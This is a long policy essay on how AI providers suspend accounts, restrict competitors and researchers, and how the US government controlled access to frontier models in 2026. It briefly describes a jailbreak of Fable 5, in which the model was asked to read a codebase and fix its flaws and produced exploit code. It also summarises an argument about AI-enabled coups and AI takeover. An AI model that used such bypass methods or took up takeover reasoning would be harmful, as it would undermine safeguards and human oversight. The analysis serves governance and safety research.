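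Retention can help an innocent customer here. If OpenAI has stored the conversation, a reviewer can read it and see that the text flagged as an attack was a CV. Under zero data retention, the reviewer would have little beyond the classifier's output unless the customer had kept a copy and was willing to share it. A law firm might have to disclose a client's documents to prove it had done nothing wrong.

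Neither company sends appeals to an independent decision-maker. OpenAI uses human review for some flags because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. Its own staff also handle appeals, which OpenAI describes as a review "to confirm the outcome". The wording may be careless, but it is an unfortunate way to describe a process that ought to be open to reversing the outcome. A mistake can also affect more than one account, since OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect new ones.

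OpenAI's account rules also set no deadline for deciding an appeal. In the cybersecurity process, a decision that takes eight days comes after the suspension has ended. One simple remedy would be to restore access automatically if OpenAI hasn't decided within, say, two working days, except in cases of suspected weapons work or an attack in progress.

### What EU law would add

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires much of what is missing, though for other kinds of service. A hosting service that suspends an account over a user's content must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated means and how the user can challenge the decision. Online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public, must offer a free complaint procedure supervised by people. A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified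 outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform pays the fees if the user wins, but it doesn't have to accept the decision.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, undergo annual independent audits and set up a separate compliance function, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. These duties apply from January 2027. They don't give a suspended user a right of appeal, because the rules on giving reasons, handling complaints and settling disputes out of court apply to hosting services and online platforms, and a search engine isn't automatically either.

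The designation also rests on ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They think a further designation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms, is no longer far-fetched, but that would depend on search too. Anthropic similarly accepts in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the DSA, but holds that others don't.

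A security firm that loses API access to a model therefore probably can't rely on these rights. A 2019 EU regulation gave business users of marketplaces and app stores the right to reasons and, usually, 30 days' notice before termination. But it covered services that connect businesses with consumers, and a company that buys model access for its own work isn't using such a service. Data protection law also lets individuals contest some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Whether losing an AI account is serious enough would depend on the case.

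Lawmakers could extend the platform rules to model providers, and the cost looks manageable. Anthropic turned down about 50,000 appeals in the second half of 2025. If a tenth of those users had gone to an outside body at $200 a case (both numbers are guesses), the bill would have been about $1 million. It would be harder to find reviewers who can judge whether a virology conversation was dangerous and can be trusted to read it. Ninety days is also far too long for a firm with a client waiting. Outside settlement would probably help mostly by giving the provider a reason to take the first appeal more seriously.

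### Would detailed reasons help attackers?

Providers have a serious objection to giving fuller reasons. An attacker with 50 accounts could collect 50 explanations, work out how the provider detects misuse and change tactics. The Digital Services Act makes a similar concession by not requiring a statement of reasons for restricting deceptive bulk advertising.

The objection that disclosure helps attackers applies to some facts much more than to others. If a provider reveals that it linked several accounts through a shared payment card, the attacker will use different cards next time. The classifier's exact threshold and signals are just as useful to an attacker. But the attacker already knows which requests they sent, when and from where, while the victim of a stolen key knows none of this.

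Identifying the request that triggered a flag would reveal more, because an attacker could then reword that request and keep the rest. Yet both companies already reveal this in other settings. OpenAI returns an error on the specific request when it blocks a customer with zero data retention, and Anthropic shows ordinary Fable users which message it sent to a weaker model. Because they accept the risk in those cases, they can't easily argue that it justifies withholding all detail when someone loses a whole account.

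A provider could reasonably give everyone the policy, the dates and the key involved, and show the detection method only to an independent reviewer. It could tell verified customers more, since it knows who they are and they have a valuable permission to lose. Anthropic is already starting to do this for large companies, whose security teams get a Safety Case to investigate. An individual may get only a form letter, even though the account can matter just as much to them.

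### Safe harbours for researchers

Testing a model's safeguards in order to report weaknesses looks like an attack. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for people who do this work. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts.

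That August, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation. They found that developers could suspend or close researchers' accounts when enforcing their policies, and that few had adequate appeals processes. They recommended a fast track for researchers' appeals and broader safe harbours. They warned that developers who control access can favour research that suits their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat.

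The verification programmes of 2026 gave researchers part of what was proposed. Independent researchers can now apply to either company for fewer cybersecurity restrictions, which should prevent some mistaken blocks. But the programmes are mainly for people who use a model to test other software. Someone who wants to show that the model's own safeguards fail may need to break the provider's policies, and the provider can then withdraw its approval.

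A safe harbour could attract attackers who pretend to be researchers. Providers could limit this by asking people to register a project beforehand and report what they find. The usual blocks would stay in place, so the safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension without giving them dangerous answers. An outside body would judge good faith better than the provider, which may be embarrassed by the results. But if only universities could register projects, independent researchers would again be left unprotected.

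A fast track is easier to set up, but it helps only after a suspension. There also seems to be little reason to limit it to researchers, since a hospital whose security team has lost access during an attack needs an answer at least as urgently.

From January 2027, EU law will also let vetted researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider this a significant advantage of the ChatGPT designation, and it could eventually give outsiders better evidence about enforcement than forum posts do. This access doesn't stop OpenAI from closing the accounts of researchers who test its safeguards.

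## Restrictions on competitors and the provider's own use

Some of a provider's customers, whom it can refuse or suspend, are also its competitors. OpenAI's engineers have used Anthropic's Claude, and start-ups that sell programming tools often run them on Claude, although Anthropic also sells its own. A provider that turns away one of these customers may be preventing harm, protecting its sales, or both.

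The design of a rule is usually better evidence than the provider's motives or stated reasons, because a company can sincerely believe that its own success makes the world safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic's safety practices spread to other companies and that they spread better when Anthropic is ahead, though he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Useful questions about a rule's design are whether rivals and ordinary customers face the same rule, whether a narrower one would protect the public just as well, and whether the provider accepts a similar limit itself.

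Fable's block on writing exploits treats customers equally, since the same classifier applies to a hospital and a rival laboratory. If Anthropic blocked exploits only for companies with competing security products, it would be hard to believe that safety was the reason. But unequal treatment doesn't prove a bad motive. Few ordinary customers could use a model's answers to train a frontier model, so a provider may have a real reason to worry more about those who could.

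### Terms against building competing models

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", as The American Bazaar reported in 2025. OpenAI's terms similarly ban using its models' output to develop competing models.

Anthropic's wording is broad. Claude writes, programs, searches and analyses documents, so a lot of business software competes with it in some way. Anthropic can't enforce the clause against all the companies that sell this software without losing much of its business, so it has to choose which ones to act against.

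The non-compete clause is poorly targeted as a safety measure. When Anthropic restricted help with frontier model development, it said it was worried about developers without comparable safeguards. But the clause applies to a competitor with excellent safeguards and not to a careless company whose products don't compete with Anthropic's. A ban on training models with Claude's answers would address copying and still let customers sell whatever products they liked.

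The clause makes more sense as an ordinary business term. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model understandably doesn't want to help a rival catch up, but that doesn't make the clause a safeguard. A provider that enforces it should say whether it does so for business or safety reasons.

### Blocks on distillation and frontier development

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can be cheap. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would have cost $125,000 at the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model from scratch. The copy would be worse than the original, but its developer would have skipped a lot of research.

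The model's internal reasoning is particularly valuable to an imitator because it gives the steps for solving a hard problem as well as the result, so Anthropic's distillation classifiers block attempts to extract it.

These blocks serve safety as well as sales. An imitator gets some of the original model's abilities without having to copy its safeguards, and if the imitator publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them. The blocks also apply to every customer and cover a fairly narrow set of requests, so they look much more like a genuine safeguard than the non-compete clause does. They can't stop someone from training on ordinary answers, which look the same whether a student or a rival asks for them, so providers have to detect this copying through account records and unusual traffic volumes.

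The frontier development classifiers do less well. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists writing kernels (the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip) for certain AI accelerators as an example of a restricted task. Anthropic refers blocked security firms and biologists to its verification programmes but offers no such programme for AI developers. A university group with strong safeguards therefore can't earn an exemption, although Anthropic's own engineers do this kind of work with Claude every day.

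### Windsurf

In early June 2025, Anthropic sharply cut Windsurf's direct access to two Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a start-up with a programming assistant, for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that these reports were the main reason for the cut and said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

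Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, replied that the company had wanted to pay for the full capacity and had received little notice, The American Bazaar reported. Windsurf could get some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, but not enough.

OpenAI's expected takeover of Windsurf explains why Anthropic cut that company's access in particular. A shortage of computers is a believable reason for cutting some customer's access, but it doesn't explain the choice of Windsurf, and Anthropic offered no safety reason. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) pointed out that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent at the time. OpenAI never completed the purchase, and another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July.

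### OpenAI

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July 2025, shortly before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API instead of the ordinary chat interface, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

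OpenAI described its use as "industry standard". It said it respected Anthropic's decision but found it disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) summarised OpenAI's defence as testing rather than training. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

That exception matters because rivals are among the few outsiders with the skill to find serious faults in a frontier model. But it is hard to separate benchmarking from product development. If OpenAI compares the two models on 1,000 programming tasks and then trains GPT-5 on the kinds of task it did worse on, the same test has served both purposes. Anthropic wrote the term, decided that OpenAI had broken it, and decides which tests remain acceptable.

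### Exclusion by ownership

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies controlled by owners in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that this includes any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. A design studio in Singapore would lose access if a Chinese company owned 51% of it, but might keep access if that company owned 49% and didn't control it in some other way.

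Anthropic mainly argued that a government can legally compel a parent company to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, and that staff at a foreign subsidiary may find it hard to resist. Anthropic also worried about military uses and distillation. Its commercial reason was that these companies could use its models to compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries.

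Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies excludes game studios as well as AI laboratories, so it doesn't single out competitors. It also cost Anthropic revenue, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Accepting a loss that large is decent evidence that Anthropic's security argument was sincere, although weakening Chinese developers could eventually be worth more to it than the lost sales.

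A narrower rule might have blocked only sensitive functions for these companies. It would have done little about distillation, which can use answers that look harmless, but it would have dealt with much of the military risk and let the game studio keep its programming assistant. The US Treasury uses a comparable test for sanctions, based on ownership of 50% or more, but a company can apply for a licence. Anthropic's announcement contains no procedure for exceptions.

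### The provider's own staff

A provider's employees have the least restricted access. They use new models before customers do, sometimes in versions that refuse almost nothing, and can use them for the frontier development work that Anthropic restricts for everyone else. This access is now a real advantage. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit' on AI* (2026).

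On 30 November Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and to give people time to understand a model before it contributes to its successor. Amodei recommends that the law require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency increase this substantially. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he proposes, though he said the company might lengthen it.

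Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the effects for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These medians are very uncertain. They assume the wait remains in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and the longer version assumes the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. A company that treated small upgrades as the same model could avoid much of the delay. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful as practice, but wants a longer one.

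The wait does little to reduce the provider's advantage over outsiders. In a hypothetical example, a new model makes research 20% faster and Anthropic's staff have it for 90 days before anyone else. They would gain 18 days of extra progress without the wait and about 15 with it. Anthropic's pause on general releases has no fixed end date, so it could lengthen the period of exclusive access. The company has also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, but its researchers could still have months of exclusive use.

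The wait is still more than a public relations exercise, because it slows Anthropic somewhat in a close race and limits its own researchers in a way that none of its other restrictions on AI development does. But the company decides which models count as new and which work counts as capabilities research, and it can end the experiment whenever it likes.

### The argument against exclusive access

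*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what a few people inside a developer or a government could do with models much stronger than anyone else's. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. Leaders who could replace those people with AI systems would no longer need their cooperation. A small group with exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking could build up enough power to take control of a country.

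This would be more likely if AI took over AI research, because the leading developer might then turn a small lead into a large one. Secrecy would also make it more likely by preventing others from noticing in time to respond. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share information about their models' capabilities and give several independent groups access to the models. They also want security measures that work against insiders, so that even a senior executive can't secretly obtain a version without safeguards.

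Sharing a dangerous model gives more people the chance to misuse or steal it, though Davidson and colleagues don't propose giving it to the public. A parliament's security staff, a rival developer and an independent testing body could each use the model on the provider's computers without receiving its weights. But if the provider chose these groups, it could favor its friends. It would also be difficult to give a rival enough access to act as a check without helping it to catch up, which non-compete terms are meant to prevent.

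Another objection is that no company has had this kind of lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on hacking tasks within about three weeks, and open-weight models did so in five to seven months. This is reassuring about today's models, but less so about models that a company keeps for its own use, because outsiders can't measure a gap they don't know about.

The online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* also compared the importance of human and AI takeovers. If AI systems might seize power anyway, preventing a human coup might sometimes only leave room for an AI one. One participant argued that a human attempt would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems heavily and would have few people to control those systems. If that's right, limits on exclusive access protect against both kinds of takeover.

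### What a claimant would have to prove

A company that sued under competition law after losing access would usually fail. US and EU law generally let businesses choose their customers, but make exceptions for companies with great market power.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Monopoly power, which courts rarely find with a market share below about 65% | Dominance, which courts usually presume above 50% |
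| The refusal | The provider ended a voluntary, profitable relationship and still sells the product to similar customers | The claimant can't compete without the service and has no realistic substitute |
| Harm or purpose | The only conceivable purpose was to give up profit now and gain more later by excluding competition | The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the claimant |
| Typical defence | An ordinary business reason | An objective justification, such as security |

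The US column follows the test that the federal appeals court for California and other western states applied to the chipmaker Qualcomm in 2020. The EU column follows the Court of Justice's 1998 judgment in *Bronner*, about a newspaper that wanted to use a rival's home-delivery network.

The requirement to show a sacrifice of profit is the hardest part of a US claim. Let $m$ be the profit the provider loses by dropping the customer, $r$ the profit it makes by selling the freed capacity to someone else, and $e$ its later gain from a weaker competitor. The refusal pays if

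$$r + e > m.$$

If $r$ is at least as large as $m$, the refusal pays even when $e$ is zero, and the provider has an innocent explanation. So the claimant needs evidence that $r$ is smaller than $m$. Suppose the customer brought in $4 million of profit a year. If other customers were waiting for the same computers and would have brought in as much, the provider sacrificed nothing. Kaplan's remark about scarce capacity would therefore have helped Anthropic in court, even though he said capacity wasn't the main reason.

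Windsurf could have shown that it had an earlier relationship with Anthropic and that Anthropic kept selling Claude to similar companies. It would almost certainly have failed to prove monopoly power, because OpenAI and Google sold competing models. A security firm might do better by defining a narrow market, such as models that can write working exploits, and arguing that one provider dominated it in April 2026. But a judge is unlikely to find monopoly power if that dominance ended after three weeks.

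European law has become somewhat more favourable to claimants. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that when a dominant company has developed a platform for others to use, a claimant doesn't have to prove that access is indispensable. An API built for outside developers largely fits this description. The provider must still be dominant, and it can refuse access to protect the platform's security, which is the reason an AI provider would probably give. German law goes further and can protect a customer that depends on a supplier and has no reasonable alternative, even if the supplier isn't broadly dominant.

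### Common carriers and equal treatment

Legislators could instead require providers to serve customers on equal terms. Common carriers such as railways and telephone companies have long had to serve anyone on reasonable terms. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed similar rules for AI, including non-discrimination requirements and separation between companies' different lines of business. Under strict separation, a company that sells a model couldn't also sell a programming assistant that competes with its customers' products.

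A duty to serve customers can extend to dangerous goods. Railways in the United States generally have to accept even chlorine if the shipper follows federal safety rules. A railway can't refuse because it dislikes the shipper, and the federal government, rather than the railway, decides what counts as safe. A similar duty for AI would let a provider keep its classifiers and identity checks but not use them more strictly against a competitor.

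There are serious objections to requiring providers to serve their competitors. Unlike a shipper using a railway, a customer can use a model's answers to help copy it. A developer forced to supply its competitors may also invest less, which is one reason US courts are wary of such duties. Computing capacity is scarce, so a regulator would have to decide who gets it and at what price. Otherwise, a provider could comply by quoting rivals an absurdly high fee. A full duty to serve would also require a provider to accept customers even when it had real suspicions about them that it couldn't prove.

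A limited non-discrimination duty would avoid most of these problems. The provider would publish its grounds for refusal, apply them equally to competitors and similar customers, and give a reason when it made an exception. It could still ban training on its outputs. Under this duty, Anthropic could have reduced Windsurf's capacity during a shortage if it had made comparable cuts for other programming tools, but not because of a rumoured takeover. The duty would be much easier to enforce than full common carriage, though a regulator would still need access to the provider's records.

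### Agreements between competitors

If every provider followed the same access rules, a customer refused on safety grounds couldn't go to a less careful company. But competitors who agree on whom to serve, or on when to release a product, may break antitrust law. US law treats an agreement between companies much more strictly than one company's own decision, and a claimant challenging an agreement doesn't need to prove that any of the companies has a monopoly.

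On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Much of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed with him.

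The subscribers would have to prove that the companies agreed to act and didn't just exchange opinions. Similar behaviour alone isn't enough under US law, because each company may have decided separately that slowing down was wise. Public support from three rivals within a day is somewhat stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that they committed to carrying out the idea. The subscribers would also have to show how they were harmed. They don't object to the companies asking for regulation or for an antitrust exemption.

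Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Others suspect the companies of using safety to limit competition:

- Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
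- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

Some senators were more sympathetic. Gold (2026) reported that they had tried to add a narrow AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which reports antitrust experts' views on whether safety cooperation between AI companies needs special protection. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. One warned of a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition.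 The Chamber does not name the experts or say how many it surveyed, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is.

The risk depends a lot on what the providers share. Suppose they want to stop a criminal banned by OpenAI from moving to Anthropic. If they exchange technical signs of an attack, such as stolen card numbers, each company can still decide for itself whom to ban. A shared minimum standard for identity checks is riskier, because it could exclude small customers and raise costs for new providers. An agreement to refuse anyone that one member had banned would carry the most legal risk, because a court could treat it as a group boycott. It would also be the worst option for honest customers, since one provider's mistake would cut them off from every major model.

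Providers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended this. The letter would give providers some reassurance, but it wouldn't stop a private suit like the subscribers', because it covers only the department's intentions.

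## Government control over who gets access

Until June 2026, American providers largely decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. That month the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit a launch to customers officials had approved. Officials have since had a say in who gets the most capable models first, under rules they refuse to publish.

### The executive order of 2 June

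President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directs security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models".

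The order invited developers to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets early access, and to choose those partners together with officials. If the government's review delayed the partners by the full 30 days, it would take up between a seventh and a fifth of the five to seven months that defenders had with Mythos Preview before open-weight models caught up.

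Other parts of the order dealt with problems that Project Glasswing had exposed. Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which ones to patch first. He also told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Under its own terms, the order can't be used to create a mandatory licence for new models, and it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. A company left off the list of partners therefore can't sue the government just for breaking the order.

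### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent it a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

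Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. To comply more narrowly, it would have needed proof of nationality from every user. It normally asked for identity documents mainly from people who wanted fewer restrictions. Access rules based on nationality would extend identity checks to users in the default tier.

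The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send these letters without consulting the public, and had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework plausible on its face and noted that this letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

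A provider probably doesn't export anything by answering a prompt, because the weights stay on its computers and the user receives only text. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department's rules treat giving source code to a foreigner as an export, but don't count "theoretical or potential access" to a technology. The department has also classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

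The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. But the rules on foreigners inside the country exclude compiled code, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from it. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in listed countries, including Russia and China, but the ban covered Canadians and Japanese too.

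A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued over the directive on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never settle the legal question.

### How serious was the Amazon finding?

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed a safeguard on Fable 5 and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

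The government's reasons became public mainly through David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that gave users a working cyber weapon. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that officials used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

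Anthropic replied that the finding gave an attacker nothing new. It tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond what other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the ban, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

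Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, and Stamos reached much the same view. Their evidence is strong on the harm from this bypass but weaker on what it implied about other bypasses. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so an official who saw one safeguard fail within days of launch could reasonably worry about which capabilities the next failure would make available.

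That worry would justify urgent testing, but it is a weak reason to withdraw the model worldwide. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which makes it harder to see the ban as a consistent safety rule. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, providers could release almost nothing, because nobody knows how to prevent all such jailbreaks. This is a good objection to such a rule, though the government never said it was applying one.

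### GPT-5.6 and the end of the controls

On 26 June OpenAI announced that only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use GPT-5.6 Sol at first. It had planned an open launch but limited access at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let it return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported. For the next few days, Mythos 5 was in use while Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed off. This was understandable because officials could check a short list of American organisations but not every member of the public who used Fable.

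The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a stricter classifier. Many Glasswing partners, including those outside the United States, still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with officials. OpenAI received clearance for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it also committed to letting government partners test models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and those models' safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic staff would help with the testing. The company promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research.

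### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no common standard for judging Amazon's finding. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Its June proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria, which the last column below applies to the finding as Anthropic described it.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
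| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Speeds up even experts | Low, since weaker models matched it |
| Breadth | Works for one narrow task | Works for many targets or techniques | Probably low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Possibly high, since the request was simple |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely known | Possibly high, since others could think of it |

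The June proposal doesn't include a formula for combining the scores, so two people could agree on all four and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3 and the finding scores 0, 1, 3 and 3. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which looks moderately serious, but multiplying them gives 0. Multiplying seems more accurate here, because a trick that gives attackers nothing new does little damage however easy it is.

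A shared scale would at least have made clear which facts were in dispute in June, but it would not have bound the government. Some of the companies drafting it will also have their own models rated on it. If officials adopted the scale, they would still have to decide what score justifies ordering a model's withdrawal, the decision that caused the trouble.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

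In July the White House launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a CNBC report that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and said companies took part voluntarily.

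A list of government records, released in October, partly supports what CNBC's sources said. It includes 28 messages that officials sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". So the government, as well as the providers, was reviewing some of the earliest users. The list doesn't show whether a provider could have given access to a partner that officials hadn't cleared.

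The administration completed its framework for pre-release testing around 1 August. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Open-weight models are exempt. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. If those limits cover the provider's own researchers, they could reduce the provider's exclusive use of a new model more than Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait does.

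Officials presented the final text to selected companies but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have to work largely from memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling developers "you know what I mean", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Companies outside the meetings know even less, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that they might not volunteer for the review as a result.

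Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know the legal authority for the framework, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

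Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October. Officials withheld all 60 pages they had found:

- The seven-page framework, partly on national security grounds.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. It claimed exemptions for internal deliberations and legal advice, among others.
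- The 28 messages about partners, because the names came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

Some of this secrecy is sensible because, as with Glasswing, a full list of partners would help thieves, and developers could train a model to do well on a published test. Neither reason explains why a company can't know whether its model is covered or how to challenge that decision. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler measure of computing power or capability, so developers could tell whether to expect a review.

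The public also lost access to some of the government's test results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, in June to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause can't have covered every report, since CAISI and its British counterpart later published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

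### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for AI. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asks which models the system covers and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments. He sets out the argument in more detail in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

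In Conner's view, no single step created a licence, but together the steps have the same effect as one. The government sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets it early, and influences when the public can have it. Developers could refuse in theory, but after watching Anthropic lose two products overnight, they have good reason to treat a request as an order. OpenAI limited its launch two weeks after Anthropic's loss.

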